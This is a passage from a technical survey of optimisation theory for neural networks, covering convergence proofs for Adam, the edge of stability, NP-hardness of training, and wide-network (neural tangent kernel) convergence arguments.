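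Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that every *analytic* function satisfies the inequality. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series around each point. Softplus and GELU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, are analytic, and so is the squared-error loss of a network that uses them.

### Adam with full gradients

Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, extended this argument to Adam. They consider a fully connected network with an analytic activation function and a squared-error loss on a fixed data set. Adam uses the full gradient at every step, with any $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ from 0 up to but not including 1. The learning rate at step $n$ stays between two fixed multiples of $n^{-\nu}$, for some $\nu$ above ¾ and at most 1. If the weights stay bounded, then there are a point $w^*$ and a number $\rho>0$ such that at every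 step

$$\lVert\nabla f(w^*)\rVert+|f(w_n)-f(w^*)|+\lVert w_n-w^*\rVert^{\rho}\ \le\ \rho\,\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{n}j^{-\nu}\Bigr]^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side tends to zero. The first term doesn't depend on $n$, so it must be zero, which makes $w^*$ a stationary point. The other two terms show that the loss and the weights both converge.

The same result holds for ten other optimisers: classical momentum, Nesterov's accelerated gradient, RMSprop, Adamax, Nadam, Nadamax, Adan, AdaBelief, AMSGrad and Yogi. Earlier proofs that Adam's weights converge for general losses of this kind required $\beta_1$ to approach 1 or to vary with the learning rate, but engineers normally fix it at about 0.9.

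Adam doesn't follow the gradient exactly and can raise the loss, so the argument for gradient descent needs two changes. First, if the weights are bounded, so are the gradients, which keeps Adam's denominators within fixed limits. Each weight's step is then its averaged gradient times a factor that lies between two fixed positive multiples of the learning rate. The averaged gradient differs from the current one by at most a multiple of the learning rate.

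Second, the proof shows that a step can raise the loss by at most a multiple of the cube of the learning rate. Under the theorem's schedule, these bounds have a finite sum over all steps. The current loss plus the sum of the bounds for the remaining steps therefore never increases, and the proof applies the inequality to this total instead of to the loss alone.

The lower limit on $\nu$ comes from the steps at which the gradient is small compared with the learning rate. The proof bounds the length of each such step by a multiple of $n^{-p}$, where $p$ is at most $2\nu-\tfrac12$. These bounds have a finite sum only if $p$ exceeds 1, which requires $\nu>\tfrac34$. If $\nu>1$, the learning rates have a finite sum, so the weights could stop short of a stationary point, as they did in the run on $w^2$ that ended at 0.42.

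The theorem has a large advantage over the rates for small gradients because it needs no smoothness constant that holds for all weights. The gradient only has to change at a limited rate within each bounded region, as it does for every analytic loss. However, the theorem assumes that the weights stay bounded forever, which nobody can check from a finite run. It also requires full gradients, which developers of large models don't compute at each step. Even when the theorem applies, the weights may converge to a saddle or a poor local minimum.

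The rate is also slow. At $\nu=1$, the sum in the bound is about 14.4 after a million steps, and doubling it takes about 2 trillion steps. At $\nu=0.8$, halving the bound reached after a million steps takes about 30 million steps in total. These figures describe only the shape of the bound, because Ibragimov and Jentzen don't compute $\rho$. They prove that each run has some suitable $\rho$, which may depend on the entire run, so a large enough value is compatible with any behaviour in the first billion steps. The condition on the learning rate doesn't constrain a finite run either, since any finite sequence of positive learning rates can begin a schedule that satisfies it.

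### ReLU networks and automatic differentiation

The losses of ReLU networks have kinks, so they are not analytic, but most of them are *tame*. Roughly, the graph of a tame function consists of finitely many smooth pieces, and so does the graph of every function built from it with ordinary algebra. The precise definition excludes functions that oscillate infinitely often, such as $\sin(1/w)$, and functions with grooves that wind around a circle forever. It includes networks built from ReLUs, exponentials and logarithms.

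*Stochastic Subgradient Method Converges on Tame Functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) proves a convergence theorem for SGD on such losses. It assumes that the weights stay bounded, the learning rates shrink suitably, and the noise has zero mean and bounded variance. Then, with probability one, the loss converges, and every point that the weights keep returning to is stationary in a version of Goldstein's sense in which the radius shrinks to zero. The theorem doesn't prove that the weights converge, since they could still drift for ever among stationary points with the same loss.

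Training software computes gradients by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule to one component of the network after another. This can give the wrong slope when a component is at a kink, where the software must still return some number. For ReLU, the usual choice is 0. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(w)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w)$ equals $w$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at $w=0$ the software returns 0 for each part and hence 0 for the whole, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

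Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative Set Valued Fields, Automatic Differentiation, Stochastic Gradient Methods and Deep Learning*, extended the theory to the values that automatic differentiation software returns. They proved that for tame losses these values differ from true gradients only on a set of weights with zero volume, and that a similar convergence theorem holds for SGD that uses them. The theorem uses a still weaker definition of stationarity, which includes false stationary points like the one at $w=0$ in the example.

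### How minibatches change Adam's limit

Replacing full gradients with minibatch gradients harms Adam more than it harms SGD. Adam's denominator includes the current gradient, so a rare large gradient counts for less than it should.

The convex problems in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* rely on this. A version with small numbers has one weight, confined to the interval from $-1$ to 1, and linear losses whose slopes cycle through 3, $-1$ and $-1$. The average slope is ⅓, so the average loss is lowest at $-1$. With $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.1$, Adam's three steps in each cycle soon settle at about $-1.05$, $+0.76$ and $+0.97$ times the learning rate. Each cycle therefore moves the weight to the right by about 0.68 times the learning rate, until it reaches 1, where the average loss is highest.

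A $\beta_2$ of 0.1 is far from normal practice, but in *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) prove that a milder error remains at the usual settings. In their problem, each data point randomly takes one of two values, and the loss is the average squared distance from the weights to the data, which is minimised at the mean of the data. With suitably shrinking learning rates, SGD converges to this minimiser. Adam does so at every batch size if and only if the data are distributed symmetrically, which for two distinct values means that they are equally likely.

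The error is often tiny. Suppose the data equal 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the minimiser is 0.1. For $\beta_2$ close to 1 and a batch of $M$ examples, a first-order calculation puts Adam's limit below the minimiser by about

$$\frac{0.4\,(1-\beta_2)}{M}.$$

With $\beta_2=0.999$ and one example per batch, Adam settles near 0.0996. With a hundred examples per batch, the error is about 0.000004. Dereich and colleagues prove a general error bound of the same form for strongly convex losses. If Adam's weights stay bounded and the batches are large enough, the distance to the minimiser is at most a multiple of $(1-\beta_2)/M$ plus a multiple of the square root of the learning rate. The theorem disproves exact convergence to the minimiser, but the difference may never be noticeable in a run with large batches.

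*Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* proved that if the learning rate stays constant, the weights do not converge to any point. This is because the gradients of different minibatches usually differ even at a minimiser, and Adam rescales them by their typical size, so its steps remain comparable to the learning rate.

### Networks whose gradients stay large

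Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 for 90 passes through ImageNet, using the standard schedule of dividing the learning rate by ten every 30 passes. They saw the loss level off while the gradient stayed large.

The gradient might have been large because the learning rate was too high, so they repeated the run with constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient didn't vanish in any of these runs, and it was larger at the lower rates. At 0.1 it stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.5. Training might also have ended too early, so they extended the run at 0.01 to 300 passes, but saw no clear progress after about the fiftieth.

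A third possibility was measurement error, because noise in a sample of images makes the gradient look larger than it is. For one network, the estimated size fell from 2.68 on the smallest samples to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 on the three largest, the last of which had about 160,000 images, so the estimate was evidently approaching a value well above zero. The same pattern appeared in Transformer-XL, a language model trained on the WikiText-103 collection with one decaying and three constant learning rates.

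When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on a smaller problem, classifying the small images in CIFAR-10, the gradient did go to zero. The network could fit its training data almost perfectly, and with the usual classification loss and bounded weights, a loss near zero forces the gradient near zero. Whether gradients vanish in practice therefore depends partly on whether the network is large enough to fit its data.

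Zhang and colleagues use an *invariant measure* to describe a loss that levels off while the weights keep moving. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over weights that a further update leaves unchanged. In the example where gradient descent on $w^2$ alternates between 1 and $-1$, it gives each point probability ½. They prove that the average change in the loss per step tends to zero for networks trained by SGD with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The proof requires small enough initial weights but no smoothness constant.

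This conclusion is weak. If a loss stays within a fixed range, its net change is limited, so its average change per step must approach zero as the run gets longer. The proof mainly has to show that the weights stay bounded. The theorem does not establish whether the average loss converges or how high it is.

None of these measurements contradicts Ibragimov and Jentzen's theorem, which assumes full gradients, smooth activations and learning rates that shrink for ever.

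### The edge of stability

Minibatch noise keeps weights moving, but a network's weights often oscillate even with full gradients. The cause can be seen on the quadratic loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, where each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. If the sharpness $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step, as $w$ did on $w^2$ at learning rate 1.1. Classical theory therefore recommends a learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$ throughout the run.

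In practice the sharpness rises to the threshold $2/\eta$. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured it during full-batch gradient descent on many networks. They trained one, with two hidden layers of 200 units, to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. While the sharpness was below $2/\eta$, it kept increasing, a tendency they call *progressive sharpening*. At a learning rate of 0.01 it reached the threshold of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the most sharply curved direction. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. In the regime that followed, called the *edge of stability*, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss rose on some steps but fell over longer periods.

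Lowering the learning rate moves the edge to a higher sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped near the new threshold. A low enough rate avoids the edge but slows training, which in one comparison took 3,700 steps at a stable rate and 1,000 at a higher one. For VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when the steps were almost infinitely small. Any learning rate below 0.32 would be stable at the initial sharpness, but staying below the threshold at the peak would require a rate under 0.0009.

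The edge of stability is a more serious problem for the descent lemma than an unknown smoothness constant $L$. The lemma requires $\eta$ to be below $2/L$, and at the edge of stability this condition fails for most of the run at every learning rate that engineers would consider reasonable.

### Why the oscillations don't grow without limit

The simplest function that can explain why training doesn't diverge is $\tfrac12yx^2$, where $y$ is the curvature in the $x$ direction. A quadratic approximation can't explain this, because its curvature is the same everywhere. The slope of $\tfrac12yx^2$ with respect to $y$ is $\tfrac12x^2$, which is positive whenever $x$ isn't zero, so gradient descent lowers $y$ whenever $x$ oscillates, and lowers it faster when the oscillation is larger.

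With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold for $y$ is 20. A run that starts at $x=0.1$ and $y=21$ is unstable, so $x$ swings back and forth more and more widely. The loss rises from 0.1 to about 22 in 35 steps. By then the oscillation has brought $y$ below 20, so the swings shrink. The run ends with $x$ near zero and $y$ near 18.9, and the loss returns to zero. In a network, progressive sharpening would then raise the curvature again and restart the cycle.

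Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a method for predicting training. Instead of following each oscillation, they calculate the average path. Suppose the weights oscillate around $\bar w$ along the direction $u$ of greatest curvature, so that $w=\bar w+xu$. Expanding the loss to third order gives

$$\nabla f(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla f(\bar w)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

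The middle term changes sign with $x$ and averages to zero. The last term does not, and it moves the weights towards lower sharpness. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, the average path follows

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt}=-\eta\Bigl[\nabla f(\bar w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)\Bigr].$$

When the sharpness is above $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows and pushes the sharpness down more strongly. When the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the oscillation shrinks. This feedback keeps the sharpness at $2/\eta$ on average, which requires $\sigma^2=-2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla S/\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$. Substituting this value leaves only the part of $-\nabla f$ at right angles to $\nabla S$, and movement in that direction doesn't change the sharpness and can't raise the loss.

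The loss at the centre of the oscillation thus falls steadily. The measured loss is higher by about $\tfrac12S\sigma^2$, or $\sigma^2/\eta$, because the weights are on the sides of a valley rather than its floor. As the oscillation grows and shrinks, the measured loss goes up and down around a falling trend.

The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is experimental. The predicted paths closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of networks, both for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The method covers only full-batch training, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain progressive sharpening but assume it. The derivation also doesn't prove that the average path converges, either to a minimum or to any other point.

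Training at the edge of stability can still converge. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent shows the same behaviour. They proved that gradient descent converges from a large region of starting points to a point with sharpness slightly below $2/\eta$. A shrinking learning rate also helps, because $2/\eta$ grows without limit as $\eta$ shrinks. If the weights of a smooth network stay bounded, so does the sharpness, and the threshold eventually exceeds any sharpness the run can reach. Ibragimov and Jentzen's theorem can therefore hold for runs that first spend a long time at the edge of stability.

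### Measurements on language models

Early studies of the edge of stability used small networks because sharpness takes a lot of computation to measure in large ones. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute that needs less computation, *critical sharpness*. This is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's proposed update would raise the loss. Finding that rate takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Critical sharpness reflects curvature only in the direction of the update, so under a quadratic approximation it can't exceed the full sharpness.

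Adam rescales the gradient for each weight, so its threshold applies to the sharpness of the loss after the same rescaling. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and no weight decay, this threshold is $38/\eta$ instead of $2/\eta$. In small GPT-style models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the rescaled sharpness stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. The critical sharpness followed the same trend but oscillated somewhat below the threshold. Kalra and colleagues found progressive sharpening in the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

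A larger set of runs shows where the edge of stability disappears. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on this approximation at a range of learning rates. If the simulated weights diverged at a learning rate close to the one the run was using, the run was at the edge.

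Most checkpoints were at the edge of stability, but there were clear exceptions. With small batches, the simulations after the early phase stayed stable at every learning rate tested. After a moderate cut in the learning rate, a run could leave the edge and later return to it, but after a large enough cut it stayed away for the rest of the run. A peak learning rate of 0.04 was on average about ten times the rate at which the simulation became unstable. Training continued at rates this far above the threshold, but it ended with a higher loss.

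Cai and colleagues also found that the loss consistently curved downward in some directions. After the initial warm-up, this negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. It still makes the quadratic approximation unstable at every learning rate, so they had to cancel it before running their simulations. A smooth loss can't curve downward in any direction at a local minimum, so the weights at these checkpoints were not at local minima, even in runs that had left the edge of stability.

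### How far convergence is out of reach

Ibragimov and Jentzen proved convergence for deep networks trained with Adam, without assuming convexity or a global smoothness constant. Or's description of convergence guarantees as "generally unattainable" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can prove convergence for deep networks. Training can also converge in practice, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the gradient vanished.

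For minibatch Adam with a constant learning rate, however, Or's description is too mild. On the problems that the non-convergence theorem covers, a guarantee that the weights converge would be false. Shrinking the learning rate removes that obstacle, but the weights may then converge to a point slightly away from the minimiser, even on a quadratic loss.

A narrower version of the claim does hold for large networks. No theorem described here specifies how many training steps will bring the weights within a known distance of their final position. Such a theorem would help engineers decide when to stop training, but it would not determine how low the loss is where the weights settle.

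## Global minima: hardness in general, proofs for very wide networks

Engineers would like training to end at a global minimum. No fast algorithm finds global minima for every network and data set, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. But gradient descent provably finds them when the network is wide enough.

### What it means for training to be NP-hard

Computer scientists usually study training as a yes-or-no question: given an architecture, a set of examples and a target loss, do any weights bring the loss that low? Finding a global minimum is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing the lowest possible loss with the target gives the answer.

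A problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. But nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every group of 300.

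A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is in NP is *NP-complete*. The usual way to prove hardness is a *reduction*, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one.

NP-hardness therefore rules out a fast algorithm only if some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still unproved in December 2026.

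### A reduction to three neurons

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proves by reduction that training is NP-complete even for a very small network. Two hidden neurons read $n$ binary inputs, and an output neuron reads the two hidden ones. Each neuron fires if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds classify every training example correctly.

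The proof starts from *set splitting*, an NP-complete problem. Given some objects and a list of sets of them, the task is to colour each object red or blue so that every set contains both colours. The paper's example has objects 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

The reduction turns each object into a negative example with a single 1 in that object's position, giving 100, 010 and 001. Each set becomes a positive example with a 1 for each member, giving 110 and 011. The all-zero input 000 is also positive. Suppose for now that the output neuron accepts only when both hidden neurons do. Then each negative example needs at least one hidden neuron to reject it, and both must accept every positive example.

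Any valid colouring gives suitable weights. If object 2 is red and the others are blue, one hidden neuron can have weights $(3,-1,3)$ and threshold $-\tfrac12$. It rejects 010, where its sum is $-1$, and accepts every positive example, where its sum is 0 or 2. The other neuron, with weights $(-1,3,-1)$ and the same threshold, rejects 100 and 001 and accepts every positive example.

Conversely, any successful weights give a colouring in which an object is red if the first hidden neuron rejects its example and blue otherwise. The first neuron accepts 000, where its sum is zero, so its threshold $t$ is negative. If objects 1 and 2 were both red, the neuron would reject 100 and 010. The weights for the two objects would then each be at most $t$, so their sum would be at most $2t$, which is less than $t$. The neuron would therefore also reject the positive example 110, which is a contradiction.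 The same argument applies to the second neuron if both objects are blue.

The actual output neuron may combine the hidden neurons in other ways, so Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples that make those alternatives useless. A fast training algorithm for this network would therefore solve every set-splitting puzzle quickly.

The difficulty depends on the choice of network as well as on the data. Blum and Rivest describe a related three-neuron network whose training is also NP-complete. However, a single neuron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any data that this network can, and linear programming trains that neuron in polynomial time. An engineer who can change the network may therefore avoid the difficulty.

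Training can remain hard even if the network only has to classify some of the examples correctly. Blum and Rivest cite Judd's earlier result that, for some networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify at least two-thirds of the examples correctly.

### ReLU networks and two-dimensional data

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. The difficulty comes from data that the ReLU can't fit exactly. In an exact fit, the weighted sum equals each positive label and is at most zero wherever the label is zero. Linear programming can find weights that meet these conditions if any exist. If none exist, an algorithm must choose the examples for which the ReLU will output zero, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of examples.

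These proofs use examples with many inputs. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs to zero error remains NP-hard when each example has only two inputs.

In Froese and Hertrich's proof, the basic component is a *levee*, a function on the plane that rises from 0 to 1, stays level along a strip, and falls back to 0. Four ReLUs can produce one. The proof uses $2\ell+29$ examples, arranged so that a function with only four fold lines can fit them in exactly $\ell$ ways, each a levee at a different angle. The angle represents a choice among $\ell$ options. Several such arrangements in one plane encode a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three variables, exactly one of which must be true.

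The result also rules out fast algorithms that guarantee a loss within some multiple of the lowest possible one. When an exact fit exists, the lowest possible loss is zero and so is any multiple of it, so such an algorithm would have to find an exact fit.

Froese and Hertrich describe an existing exact algorithm that takes $2^k n^{dk}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor, for $n$ examples, $d$ inputs and $k$ ReLUs. The running time is polynomial in $n$ if $d$ and $k$ are fixed, but $2^k n^{dk}$ is about $10^{25}$ for 1,000 examples with two inputs and four ReLUs.

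Some training problems may be harder than anything in NP. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves that training certain networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problems that reduce to this one form the class *∃ℝ* (the existential theory of the reals), which contains NP and is probably larger. One obstacle to checking a proposed solution is that it may involve irrational numbers, which can't be written exactly in finitely many digits. According to Froese and Hertrich, the 2021 proof used a specially designed network that wasn't fully connected, and later work extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs.

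Froese and Hertrich also gave more precise lower bounds on the running time, assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. This hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, and it is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis.

### Checking whether a point is a local minimum

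Even deciding whether given weights are a local minimum can be hard. When the gradient is zero, the second derivatives often settle the question, but they may be zero too. The function $x^4+y^4-3x^2y^2$ has zero first and second derivatives at the origin and rises along both axes, but it equals $-x^4$ along the diagonal $x=y$, so the origin isn't a local minimum. With many variables there are too many such directions to try. Hardness results of this kind go back to Murty and Kabadi in 1987.

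ReLU networks present a similar problem at kinks. A *piecewise affine* function consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and if 30 kinks cross at one point, about a billion pieces can meet there. The point is a local minimum only if the function doesn't decrease from it into any of these pieces. Tian and So proved in 2025 that a fast algorithm for testing this would imply P = NP. They also proved that testing for *Clarke stationarity* is NP-hard. This weaker property requires only that some weighted average of the gradients on the neighbouring pieces is zero, as at the peak of $-|w|$.

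Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, studied how the difficulty of testing stationarity depends on the number of variables, $d$. For a function written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, with a description of length $s$, direct enumeration takes $s^{O(d)}$ steps, which is polynomial for each fixed $d$. Ye proves that no deterministic algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than $d$, assuming that no deterministic algorithm for finding $k$ nodes that are all connected to each other in a large network has an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. This assumption still stands after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

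The result also covers the training losses of some shallow convolutional networks, where $d$ is the number of trainable weights. It concerns weights that lie exactly on kinks in the loss. Elsewhere, one gradient calculation is enough to test for stationarity.

### Where the hardness ends

All these results describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast training algorithm fails on some data sets, but these could be artificial encodings of puzzles that would never occur in practice. The proofs don't show how common hard data sets are.

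The results of Froese and Hertrich also assume fewer hidden neurons than examples. With at least one neuron per example, a network with one hidden layer can fit any data in which identical inputs have identical labels. One can construct such a fit by projecting the inputs onto a line that keeps distinct inputs apart, then adding neurons in order along the line. Each new neuron becomes active just after the previous example, so it can correct the output on the next example without changing the output on earlier ones. This takes polynomial time, needs no gradient descent, and works even if the labels are random.

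### How SGD and Adam can miss the global minimum

Hardness results apply to every algorithm, but only on worst-case data. Jentzen and several co-authors have proved theorems about particular optimisers on much more ordinary data. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) shows that when ReLU networks with one hidden layer can't represent the target exactly, the probability that SGD or Adam misses the lowest possible loss tends to 1 as the width grows.

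*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) extended this to deep ReLU networks and the loss on a finite data set. The theorem holds for any learning rates, even negative ones, because it relies on neurons that never receive a gradient.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and a hidden neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$. If $b$ and $w+b$ are both negative, the neuron outputs zero for every $x$. Its gradient is then zero on every minibatch, so neither SGD nor Adam ever changes it. If $w$ and $b$ start as independent standard normals, the neuron is inactive in this way with probability ⅜. In a layer of 100 such neurons, the chance that fewer than three are inactive is about 1 in $10^{17}$.

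The proof also has to show that inactive neurons raise the lowest loss the optimiser can reach. In a network with one hidden layer, three ReLUs can form a narrow bump that changes the output on one example and no others. If the data can't be fitted exactly, a network with three unused neurons could use them this way to reduce its error. Do and colleagues prove that the lowest loss with three or more inactive neurons in the first hidden layer is strictly higher than the lowest loss overall.

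The difference may be far too small to notice. If the network with 100 neurons has to approximate $x^2$, the lowest possible average squared error is about $6\times10^{-11}$ with every neuron in use and about $3.5\times10^{-10}$ with 37 inactive. The optimiser misses the global minimum, but this alone would hardly matter in practice. Both papers emphasise that their theorems are consistent with SGD and Adam finding local minima with nearly optimal losses.

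The theorems are also less relevant to networks with many inputs. With 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and the same random start, the chance that a given neuron is inactive for every possible input is below $10^{-19}$. A layer would need more than $10^{19}$ neurons for the expected number of inactive ones to reach one. In practice, more neurons may be inactive, since a neuron can output zero on all actual examples without doing so for every possible input.

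Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved that, with positive probability, the expected loss on new data never approaches its lowest possible value. This holds for every fully connected architecture with at least one hidden layer, as long as the activation function is constant on some interval. The theorem doesn't give the size of this probability, but the probability tends to 1 for networks that are sufficiently deep compared with their width.

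Very deep networks fail because an entire layer can be inactive. Neurons in later layers of a ReLU network receive only nonnegative inputs, so a neuron whose weights and bias all start negative can never become active. In a layer of two neurons fed by another two, all six weights and biases start negative with probability 1 in 64. Among 300 such layers, at least one is inactive with probability above 99%, and the network's output is then the same for every input. With ten neurons per layer, however, the estimated probability falls to 1 in $10^{33}$ for each layer, so we can conclude little from this calculation about networks of ordinary depth.

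### Why gradient descent can train very wide networks

The 2024 theorems exclude data that the network can fit exactly. When a network is wide enough to fit its data, a different argument can prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss.

Let $r$ be the list of errors on the $n$ training examples, and let the loss be $f=\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$. Let $J$ be the matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of the network's output on example $i$. The gradient of the loss is $J^\top r$. With very small steps, gradient descent follows $dw/dt=-J^\top r$, and the errors change according to

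$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-Kr,\qquad K=JJ^\top.$$

The matrix $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*. Its entry for two examples measures how much a step that changes the output on one also changes the output on the other. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays at or above some $\lambda>0$, then

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-r^\top Kr\le-2\lambda f,$$

and the loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

The same bound on the eigenvalues limits how far the weights move. The weights move at speed $\lVert J^\top r\rVert$, and the length of $r$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\sqrt\lambda$ times that speed. That length can't fall below zero, so the weights travel a total distance of at most $\lVert r_0\rVert/\sqrt\lambda$, where $r_0$ is the list of initial errors.

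It remains to show that $K$ doesn't change too much while the weights move, and this is where width matters. Consider a network with $m$ hidden neurons,

$$u(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

in which each $a_j$ is fixed at $1$ or $-1$ and training changes only the $w_j$. Assume that the inputs have length at most 1 and that the second derivative of $\sigma$ is at most 1 in size. If the weights move a total distance $D$, each row of $J$ changes by at most $D/\sqrt m$, and the whole matrix by at most $D\sqrt{n/m}$. The wider the network, the less $K$ changes.

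Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ at the start, so that the smallest singular value of $J$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$. Until that singular value has halved, $D$ is at most $2\lVert r_0\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda_0}$. But moving that distance isn't enough to halve it if

$$m>\frac{16\,n\lVert r_0\rVert^2}{\lambda_0^2}.$$

For a network this wide, the singular value therefore never falls to half its initial value. The smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays above $\lambda_0/4$, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$ and converges to zero.

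With 1,000 examples, an initial squared error of 1 on each, and $\lambda_0=0.1$, the condition requires more than 1.6 billion neurons, although 1,000 are enough for an exact fit to exist. The weights of all the neurons together move a distance of at most 200, so a typical neuron's weights move by no more than about 0.005, which is tiny if they start as standard normal numbers.

The argument works only if $\lambda_0$ is positive. If two examples have the same input, their rows of $J$ are equal and $\lambda_0=0$. If the inputs are nearly equal, $\lambda_0$ is close to zero. The bound contains $1/\lambda_0^2$, so a pair of very similar examples with different labels can make the required width very large.

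The proof for wide networks shows only that a training run from a typical random start doesn't get stuck in a bad local minimum. It doesn't rule out such minima in wide networks. Jentzen and Riekert prove that for ReLU and similar activations, every local minimum of a small network reappears in all larger ones as a local minimum with the same outputs.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The wide-network proof works because the gradient can't be small while the loss is large. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* expresses this property for a general function with lowest value $f^*$. For some $\mu>0$,

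$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2\ge\mu\,\bigl(f(w)-f^*\bigr).$$

Any stationary point is then a global minimum. The condition is a stronger version of the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent ½, because it compares the loss with the global minimum rather than the value at a nearby point.

If $f$ also has smoothness constant $L$ and the learning rate is at most $1/L$, the condition and the descent lemma together give

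$$f(w_{t+1})-f^*\le(1-\eta\mu)\,\bigl(f(w_t)-f^*\bigr).$$

The gap to the global minimum therefore shrinks geometrically. With $L=10$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\mu=0.1$, it shrinks by at least 1% per step. In the earlier example, where the initial gap was 10, the gradient falls to 0.01 within about 1,450 steps, compared with the 2 million steps needed to guarantee this from smoothness alone.

Jentzen and Riekert call the condition weaker than convexity, but strictly neither implies the other. The convex function $w^4$ fails it near zero, where the squared gradient shrinks faster than the function. The two-weight network with loss $(vw-1)^2$ isn't convex, but it satisfies

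$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=2(v^2+w^2)f,$$

so the condition holds with $\mu=2$ wherever $v^2+w^2\ge1$. It fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1.

Here $v^2+w^2$ is the neural tangent kernel for the single training example. More generally, for the loss $\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$, the condition holds with $f^*=0$ and $\mu$ equal to the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, wherever that eigenvalue is positive. The condition can't hold for all weights of a ReLU network with inactive regions, such as the one-weight network stuck at $w=-0.5$. A proof for a real network must therefore show that training stays in a region where the condition holds.

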